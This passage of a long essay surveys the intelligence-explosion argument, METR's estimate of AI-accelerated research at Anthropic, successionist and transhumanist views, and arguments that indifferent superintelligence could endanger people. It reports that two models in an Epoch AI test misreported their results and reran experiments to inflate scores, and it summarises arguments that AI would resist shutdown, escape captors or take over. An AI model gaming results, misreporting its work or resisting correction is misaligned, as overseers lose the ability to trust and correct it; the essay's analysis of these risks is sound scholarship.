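The redesign story fits the same formula. If every redesign doubles the machine's intelligence, *p* is 2 when each redesign takes half as long as the last, and about 0.74 when each takes 20 per cent longer. No real quantity becomes infinite, and a physical limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would slow the growth first. The formula would then be wrong about the endpoint, but growth in the years leading up to it could still be very fast.

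Nobody can derive *p* from first principles. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written at length about the returns on using intelligence to create more of it, calls the matter an open problem. One alternative is to fit curves to past data. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the shape that the formula gives for *p* = 2), by how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. Three of the four measures of AI ability had accelerated. The cause seems to have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented these models, so this kind of acceleration can occur without any machine improving itself.

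### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2026 a small outside team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying this feedback in Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain this, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

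Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's loop.) The main measurement is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

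Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Measurement is also getting harder in general, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* from METR's separate tests of publicly available models.

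To meet Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought progress had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already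 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Even a solid doubling would not be an intelligence explosion. If the pace doubles once and stays there, *k* has risen, but *p* may not have. An explosion requires the faster research to produce models that speed up the next round even more. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds like this, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, and one year of doubled progress can't settle that, for the same reason that the first row of the table can't.

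### What could stop the feedback

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of expert forecasts, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI can do AI research. Other researchers expect the process to stall.

The simplest reason the acceleration might stall is that discoveries get harder to make. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and a faster search uses them up sooner. Cotra accepts this. She argues that before AI helped much, companies offset the growing difficulty by hiring more people and buying more computers. Hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. She replies that this contribution can grow much faster than a workforce. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further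 acceleration, but also that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take the most important part of the reply on trust.

A research team also needs computers to test its ideas, and thinking faster doesn't produce more of them. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would need to work to double the pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well its methods use that power. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and can partly replace each other, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of the labour, so researchers would need to work about four to nine times as fast. Allowing for the easy ideas already used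 up, Cotra settles on roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. She compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside.

On the same assumption, a hundredfold increase in labour would make methods improve only ten times as fast. If labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, the limit is much tighter. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has analysed this strict case for programming. If half of a researcher's work is coding and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding would at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and people who think an explosion is likely reply that AI will soon speed up the other half as well. Choosing experiments well would also get more out of the same computers. Getting new chips is harder because it requires building factories.

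A more basic objection is that intelligence isn't one quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that minds have many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Good himself distinguished between abilities when he wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy and people in imagination. If Kelly is right, the *I* in the formula corresponds to nothing real. But the argument needs only the ability to improve AI, and a machine could be excellent at that while being bad at poetry or plumbing.

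*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on Epoch AI's test of this narrower ability in October. The researchers chose a training technique that people had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They took two leading models that had never seen the paper describing it, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialized chips to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent.

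Both models also wrote misleading reports of their work. They reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts include reasoning that this would inflate the result. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, still scored lower than it did, so carrying out an idea was difficult for them as well as coming up with one.

This is consistent with METR's finding. An assistant can make a research group much faster without being able to run a project alone, and at the company METR studied, people still chose the projects and checked the results. Epoch AI's test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye expect progress to be fast. But the test result counts against the idea that Good's loop is already running by itself. If people have to check everything the machine does, their speed limits the whole process.

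### A rapture for nerds?

The science writer John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod, who had jokingly called it the rapture for nerds, a reference to the belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the end of the world.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, people feel alienated from the world as it is, expect a new one, and look forward to living there in purified bodies. Geraci also thought these promises helped researchers win money and prestige. Beth Singler, the anthropologist from the Cambridge project on stories about AI, has found religious language in much more casual settings, such as social media, where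 some users say they have been "blessed by the algorithm" when a platform shows their work to more people. Her 2019 article on AI apocalypticism describes both hope and despair about the end of the world among people who think of themselves as secular.

The comparison fits some authors much better than others. It fits Kurzweil well, since he gives a date, promises an escape from death, and hopes to recreate his dead father as an AI. Vinge imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods", but he introduces this as a lovely dream and thinks the real outcome could be "pretty bad". Good is a poor candidate for a prophet. According to Gizmodo, he assigned a small positive probability to the existence of God so that he could learn from any new evidence.

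The resemblance helps explain why the idea attracts people with no interest in growth rates. In this story, the present generation lives at the most important moment in history, and everyone will soon be either saved or destroyed. People raised on such stories will find this one easy to remember and repeat. The story encourages both fear and hope, which may be why the same person can feel both at once.

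Whether the story is true is a separate question, because the value of *p* doesn't depend on why anyone wants it to be high. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that a single bomb could destroy the centre of a big city. People had been predicting fire from heaven for thousands of years, and the physicists were still right. Anyone who wanted to know that had to check their estimate of how much uranium the bomb would need.

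The resemblance is a reason to discount sheer confidence, because people who would believe something on any evidence are not providing evidence for it. It is also a reason to watch for predictions that are reinterpreted to fit what happened. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that the date was right and the event had taken place in heaven. Loosening the word "singularity" until it describes the present, then declaring that the singularity has arrived, is a little like that. Vinge's date of 2030 is better because he fixed it in advance and it can turn out to be wrong. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research can also turn out to be wrong. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's central estimate.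 People revised their views after the report came out, and they could have revised them the other way if METR had found no acceleration.

### A date, but no contempt

Cutie's speech is about two engineers on one space station, and they can leave. The singularity argument applies to everyone and comes with a date, such as Vinge's 2030, Kurzweil's 2045 or Cotra's conditional year. It also takes away the usual reassurance that people learn from their mistakes. Engineers make bridges and aircraft safer by studying the ones that fail, but if the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people make, they may not be able to correct a bad one.

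Vinge expects a loss of control mostly because of speed and competition. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year while half a minute passed outside, and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge also thinks that building in something like Asimov's Laws wouldn't solve the problem, because strict rules would make the machine less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He expects progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar pressure in Anthropic's October filing. In his reading, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that without it, the company will lose to its rivals.

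None of this involves a machine with a low opinion of human beings, and nothing in the growth formula represents an attitude. Vinge says that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Most people don't despise robins, so the comparison doesn't imply that the machine would despise humans.

Vinge uses the comparison with animals that Butler had made in 1863 to guess how the machines would behave. He also cites Good's rule that one should treat one's inferiors as one would like to be treated by one's superiors. Vinge calls the rule wonderful but admits that most of his friends don't believe in it, since it is hard to say what the superior party would gain. The Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted an intelligence explosion to have good consequences, called the idea that AIs would come to resent their low status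 "the stuff of science fiction". It considered competition more plausible, because people need scarce resources to stay alive and a machine might want the same resources for something else.

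## Thinkers who welcome, accept or warn of being surpassed

Some of the fullest lists of frailties outside fiction come from people who build machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote one for Scientific American in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He starts with the body. The immune system attacks tissue it should protect, cells make random chemical mistakes that no simple repair scheme could correct, and centuries of better medicine have not raised the maximum human lifespan, which he puts at about 115 years. (Jeanne Calment of France was already 119.)

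Minsky thinks the brain is just as limited. The psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures and listened to words and music. Nobody in these experiments could learn and retain more than about two bits per second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. At that rate, memorizing Shakespeare would take at least four years.

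A compact disc can't use the Shakespeare stored on it, though. Minsky concedes that the experiments don't much resemble real life, and later in the essay he praises human thinking for its flexibility. When one approach fails, a person tries another, whereas the computers of 1994 stopped or produced nonsense.

Minsky wanted people to replace their worn-out parts, including their brains. Other writers start from similar human weaknesses, but some conclude that people should make way for machines and others that people should stop building them.

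### Machines as heirs

Succession is the view that machines will, or should, take humanity's place as its heirs. Its best-known early advocate was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) illustrated how weak human reasoning is with the story of William Shanks, who spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer passed a billion digits. Moravec explained that abstract reasoning evolved recently and that people have always done it badly. He thought nobody had noticed because before computers there was "no competition to show us up". He considered people superb at seeing and moving, which evolution had refined for hundreds of millions of years, but expected machines to match them at those skills too within fifty years.

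Moravec calls the machines heirs because, in his view, people pass on culture as well as genes. They pass on culture through example, language and books, and it already contains much more information than their genes do. A fully intelligent robot would carry that culture forward without a human body, so Moravec calls such robots "the children of our minds". In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and presents this as something to look forward to.

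In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicts a "long, comfortable retirement" for humanity, paid for by taxes on automated companies. Robots would have no vote, and their makers would build laws like Asimov's into them. He has few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could design them to enjoy it. Minds that wanted to grow without limit would have to do so in space.

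Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, rejects the bondage. At a Toronto event that the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes, he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

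1. No government or organization speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He includes "augmented humans" among the possible successors. The first step is weaker than it looks, because governments that agreed on little else still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar argument in his testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He said companies are wrong to think that nobody can stop the race, since it depends on huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, and governments could restrict both. The fourth step holds better between species than within one, since people dominate chimpanzees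 but the cleverest people seldom run countries.

Sutton also gives reasons to welcome this outcome that don't depend on its being inevitable. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed beings that can design others. He thinks people may choose whether to see such beings as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He is also open to change because he thinks humanity "has not had a super good track record" morally.

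Patel accepted all four steps but wasn't reassured. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Someone who disliked the tsar in 1900, he added, would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was proposed. Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give, then said that change should be voluntary. A successionist would find this condition hard to meet, because a great many people would have to agree.

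Other defenders are less careful. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page calls superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) notes that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace people, though the post doesn't quite say so. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella comes closer to saying that. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he held a symposium on building a "worthy successor", an AI so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life.

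Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that calls this a niche position with influential believers. Resignation may be more common. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent machine to rule people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. Unlike Moravec, he expects people to survive, though without control. Critics call this outcome "handover", a label companies dislike. In late November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, denied that he or the company supported it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise, but outsiders can't easily check this inference about motives.

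*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a much-discussed essay, argues that a story in which replacement is heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort of people who work on AI and worry that it could be disastrous. In the comments, its author adds that almost no philosophers endorse these views. One commenter replied that anyone could explain away belief in AI risk in the same way, as a taste for secret and momentous knowledge. The commenter is right that such explanations don't settle anything by themselves, and the arguments for succession might still be sound.

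### From ability to worth

Page has reportedly called attempts to protect humans from extinction by AI "speciesist". The word comes from the debate about animals, where the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argued that neither a pig's species nor its lower intelligence justifies disregarding its suffering. Page's reported usage turns the word against efforts to protect the less intelligent, who in this case would be humans.

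The argument that Page's remark suggests has three steps:

1. Machines will be more capable than people.
2. A more capable being is more valuable.
3. A more valuable being may take the place of a less valuable one.

The first is a forecast and may well come true. The second conflicts with how people treat each other. People don't think a chess champion's life is worth more than a beginner's, and hospitals don't rank patients by their exam results. Even if human dignity rests on reason, a being with more reason need not have more dignity, because a quality can matter without mattering by degrees. The philosopher John Rawls compared having the capacity for morality to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre but all are equally inside. On this view, a superintelligence might deserve the same standing as a person, but it would have no claim to a higher one.

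The third step fails even if the second is true. A surgeon who saves hundreds of lives may be more useful than her neighbour, but that doesn't give her the right to take his house or his organs.

David Shapiro, a writer on AI and former successionist, takes the argument for replacing people with machines seriously but disagrees with it. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he describes people as organic machines that eat, sleep, breathe and defecate, and aren't especially strong. He sees no scientific reason why people should always remain superior to machines.

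A better argument for succession appeals to happiness rather than ability. Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total wellbeing in it. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a hundred trillion AIs with a wellbeing of only 0.01 each have a total of a trillion. If machines can feel anything, a utilitarian who counts this way should prefer the AIs, even though each is barely content. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the original version of this result, about human populations, the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

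*Eigenism* (2026) tries to block this result with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit within a group. Each member's credit is the average of what they add across all the orders in which the group could have assembled. If two members supply the same thing and the group needs it only once, each gets half the credit, and if a trillion identical AIs supply it, each gets a trillionth. Adding copies therefore adds almost no moral weight, while a person who brings something irreplaceable keeps theirs. The drawback is that worth now depends on connections. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* points out that one of the tables in *Eigenism* gives a family dog about 75 per cent of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

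The same commenter would like to see a flourishing, conscious superintelligence but still thinks succession is a bad reason to build one now. A machine whose goals went wrong would pursue something arbitrary, which might not include anyone's happiness, even its own. This is probably the most useful objection, because it can persuade people who accept the rest of the successionist case. A successionist who has shown that machines could be worthy heirs still has to show that the machines being built will be.

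Sutton might say that this misses his point, since he warns people against feeling entitled to the future merely because they were here first. Nobody has much claim to decide what the universe will look like in a million years, but a claim not to be killed or dispossessed is far more modest, and people normally grant it to each other without asking who is cleverer. Sutton also compares machines with children, and asks whether any parent would want a button that turns off a child who does wrong. Most would not, but they do expect teachers, courts and the police to restrain the child if necessary, and children take many years to become as strong as their parents.

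### Joining the machines

Ray Kurzweil describes the body much as Minsky does. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls human bodies "version 1.0" and says they are frail and "subject to a myriad of failure modes", with cumbersome maintenance rituals. He adds that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". The term "version 1.0" also implies that an upgrade will follow. Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the bloodstream to repair the body and connect the brain to computers, so that people share in whatever superintelligence can do. He defines human beings as the species that tries to go beyond its limits, and by that definition people become more human when they merge with machines.

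Minsky had the same hope. To the question of whether robots will inherit the Earth, he answered, "Yes, but they will be our children", though he also said that the distinction between "us" and "them" makes little sense, because people will have turned themselves into machines part by part.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, tried a small part of this on himself. In 1998 a surgeon put a chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights as he walked around his department. In 2002 surgeons connected a hundred electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and Warwick used the nerve's signals to move a robotic hand in England while he was in New York. He complained that humans sense little of the world, picture it in only three dimensions, and communicate through speech, which is terribly slow. He had warned in the 1990s that machines might take over, and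 he saw becoming a cyborg as a way to keep up.

Merging with machines is meant to reassure people because nobody would be left behind. Instead of a sudden defeat, there would be a series of improvements that each person could choose. Hearing aids and pacemakers already make the first steps familiar.

Moravec's description of the last step shows why some readers find the idea horrifying. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully awake patient, scans the top layer of the brain, and runs a simulation of it on a nearby computer. When the simulation matches the original tissue, the surgeon removes that tissue and moves on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the abandoned body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new body with a control for the speed of thought. At 10,000 times normal speed, a friend's three-second sentence seems to last more than eight hours. Moravec writes "That's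 life" about the growing impatience with old friends, who complain that the patient has become more like a machine.

Moravec assumes that the patient survives the procedure. Many readers will doubt it, and *The Age of Robots* gives them a reason to. In it, he suggests that people who leave Earth as machines might leave behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying. If two copies can exist at once, at most one can be the original person, and a copy that wakes up with all the right memories can't tell whether it is the original.

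Warwick predicted that cyborgs would probably look down on ordinary humans, as humans look down on other animals, which is another worry for people who refuse the upgrade. The contempt that fictional machines show for humans therefore also appears in non-fiction, but there it comes from enhanced humans. They are a more plausible source of contempt than computers, because people have a long history of looking down on others.

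Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported such projects and now attacks them, argues that merger and succession lead to the same outcome. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. An earlier essay, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), recounts an interview in which Peter Thiel, the technology investor, hesitated for a long time when asked if the human race should survive. He said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres compares this ambition with twentieth-century eugenics.

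Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, disputes a related charge, that people who want to transform humanity are the mirror image of people who would be glad to see it gone. The distinction is fair with respect to motives. Kurzweil, for example, wants his father back, which does not suggest misanthropy. But someone who likes having a body and expects to die in it may care less about motives than about whether they will still be able to refuse the transformation.

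### Danger without contempt

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, began to worry after meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired published in April 2000, quotes a passage he had found in Kurzweil's next book. The passage describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found it plausible, then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had seriously injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that the argument still needed an answer.

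Joy feared robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, because their products might copy themselves. He argued that machines that make more machines can get out of hand, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Minsky had earlier promised riches from self-copying machines. He calculated that an assembler that took a week to copy itself would produce a billion copies in less than a year, and doubling every week would indeed reach that number in thirty weeks. Joy concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies. He also doubted that anyone who moved into a machine would still be themselves or even human.

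Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. For decades he had assumed that the brain was better designed than digital neural networks, but he had come to suspect the opposite, mainly because copies of a digital model can share what they learn.

A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A company can run thousands of identical copies and train each one on different material. For example, one weight might be 0.50. A copy trained on chemistry calculates that 0.54 would improve its predictions, while one trained on French law calculates that 0.48 would. The copies average the two changes and all set the weight to 0.51. They do this many times for every weight, of which there are perhaps a trillion, so each copy ends up with some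 knowledge of both chemistry and law even though it was trained on only one of them.

People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike. The strength of a connection in a chemist's brain would be useless in a lawyer's. The chemist has to put what she knows into sentences, which by Hinton's estimate carry about a hundred bits each. The lawyer then has to work out how to change his own brain so that he might have said the same thing. When the chemist dies, whatever she didn't pass on is lost. Digital knowledge survives as long as somebody keeps the weights and can build a computer to run them.

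Hinton's comparison lists human mental weaknesses, and it frightens him. It leaves out an important human strength, the brain's efficiency, though he partly supplies this himself by noting that the brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb. Children also learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that a language model needs. Sharing knowledge is also risky for machines. In the interview with Patel, Sutton warned that a digital mind that absorbs what another has learned might take in a virus or a hidden goal, and that you might "lose your mind this way".

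Fast learning alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, but Hinton adds that gaining more control will be useful to a system with almost any goal. Moravec had described the machines as humanity's children, whereas Hinton suggested in 2025 giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

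Nick Bostrom set out the general argument in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. First, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine could have no goal except making paperclips. Second, very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A machine can't make paperclips if somebody turns it off or changes its goal, and it can make more with more energy and raw material. It therefore has a reason to resist people and take what they need, whether or not it is hostile to them.

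Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that present methods would produce such a machine. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behavior looks right, rather than writing its goals directly. This may leave it with goals slightly different from the ones they intended, and the difference only shows when it has more power. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but they invented contraception and sugar-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with odd goals could kill everyone without malice, either because they might build a rival machine or because they lived on land it wanted for power stations.

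*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this view the extinction doctrine and also bases it on AI goals incompatible with human interests. Even in the lurid version in the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI acts because people have become an impediment, not out of hatred. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the passage in which the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival.

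These writers have long complained about films. In a 2007 essay Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the people to whom he introduced the subject immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov, and he warned them against treating stories as evidence. In 2002 Bostrom described a "good-story bias", by which people overrate disasters that would make a good plot. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Films need a villain who explains himself and heroes who have a chance, so it is hard to write one about a machine that is simply pursuing some other goal.

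The remedy also depends on whether the danger is contempt or indifference. If it were contempt, engineers could train machines to be polite and to admire people, and an end to the insults would show that the danger had passed. This training would not protect people from an indifferent machine, which might be charming until they got in its way.

The argument is weakest on how badly an AI's goals would go wrong. Training is imperfect, but developers find and correct many faults, and models that learn from human writing might pick up a good deal of human decency. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections work only while people remain in charge, so people would have no chance to correct a superintelligence after its first serious failure. Others who share this worry are much less certain. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance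 that AI with the wrong goals will make normal life impossible within a year, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade. These figures are personal judgements that cannot be checked against past cases of superintelligence, since there are none.

### Who is comparing whom?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, objects to the comparison between people and machines. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Lanier argues in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that a computer may pass because it has become cleverer or because the judge has lowered the standard for being a person. He thinks people lower that standard all the time, whenever they adapt their behavior to suit a program and then admire the program for understanding them. Minsky's compact disc,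 for example, outdoes a human memory only if one defines remembering as storing bits.

In a 2024 essay for Aeon, the philosopher Alva Noë argues that computers don't think at all, and that people misdescribe human activity when they say otherwise. People don't just follow the rules of a language, a game or a piano; they also struggle with them, get fed up and change them. A chess program can win every game without finding chess difficult or wondering whether it is worth playing. Comparing the program with a human player by results alone leaves out most of what the person was doing.

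Both are persuasive about what such comparisons miss, which is a strong reason not to infer worth from ability but a much weaker reason to dismiss the warnings. A correct proof is still correct if its judge has low standards, and a chess program wins whether or not it is really playing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which requires no inner struggle. If a machine can do that better than people can, people may be in danger even if Noë is right about thinking.

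Lanier's other complaint, in his 2023 New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I.", is about responsibility. He recommends treating AI as a tool made out of many people's work, because anyone who treats it as a creature will manage it badly and forget who supplied the work. Wennerberg reports that the critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sutton, who welcomes succession, also said in Shanghai that certain organizations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

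The charge fits some people better than others. An executive who predicts a godlike machine and then asks for money to build it has an obvious interest in being believed. The charge fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they want governments to stop anyone from building it. Wennerberg declines to judge the predictions but accepts that the researchers who make them are sincere. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cutting corners often pays. They cite Volkswagen and Boeing, which are both still giants even though Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

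Newport does not believe in superintelligence, but he still blames those trying to build it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he describes OpenAI's haste to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will finish without crashing. The other drivers would be in danger even if no car ever became intelligent.

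## Why a superior machine feels like a threat

People can feel threatened by a superior machine long before it harms anyone. Two twentieth-century theories explain this feeling by how machines affect people's opinion of themselves, but they differ on what makes that effect painful.

### Shame and pride

In 1942 the German philosopher Günther Anders, a refugee from the Nazis, visited a technology exhibition in California with a friend he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders decided that T. was ashamed of his hands, which seemed clumsy and out of date beside the precise machines.

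Anders described the scene in 1956 in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings") and called the feeling "Promethean shame". Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity, usually stands for pride in human inventions. Anders thought people had begun to compare themselves with those inventions and to feel embarrassed that they were born rather than made. Nobody plans a human body the way engineers plan every part of a machine. A factory can also replace a broken light bulb with an identical one, which gives the product a kind of immortality that no person has. Asimov's robot Cutie makes similar complaints about human bodies, but here people make them about themselves.

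The evidence for this theory is thin. T. may have been bored, or Anders may have seen his own feelings in his friend. Anders pointed out that people hide their shame, so nobody should expect to see much of it. But this also means that people who show no shame can't count as evidence against the theory.

The American historian Bruce Mazlish traced people's distrust of machines to pride. In 1917 Sigmund Freud had listed three blows to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people are descended from animals, and Freud believed he himself had shown that people are not in charge of their own minds. Mazlish added a fourth in a 1967 article and a 1993 book, both called *The Fourth Discontinuity*. He argued that each earlier blow had erased a sharp line between human beings and the rest of nature, and that the line between people and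 machines was the last one left. He thought this line would have to go too, and that people would distrust technology until they accepted its loss.

Freud's list is questionable as history. In medieval cosmology the centre of the universe was its lowest and least perfect place, so losing that position was not obviously a humiliation. But testing Mazlish's idea does not require settling what people felt about Copernicus.

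Anders's theory predicts that a machine hurts people's pride by being better than they are, so even a crane could do it, while Mazlish's predicts that a machine hurts their pride by being like them, even if it does nothing especially well. Psychologists have since run experiments that vary both how humanlike a robot is and how well it performs.

### Realistic and identity threat

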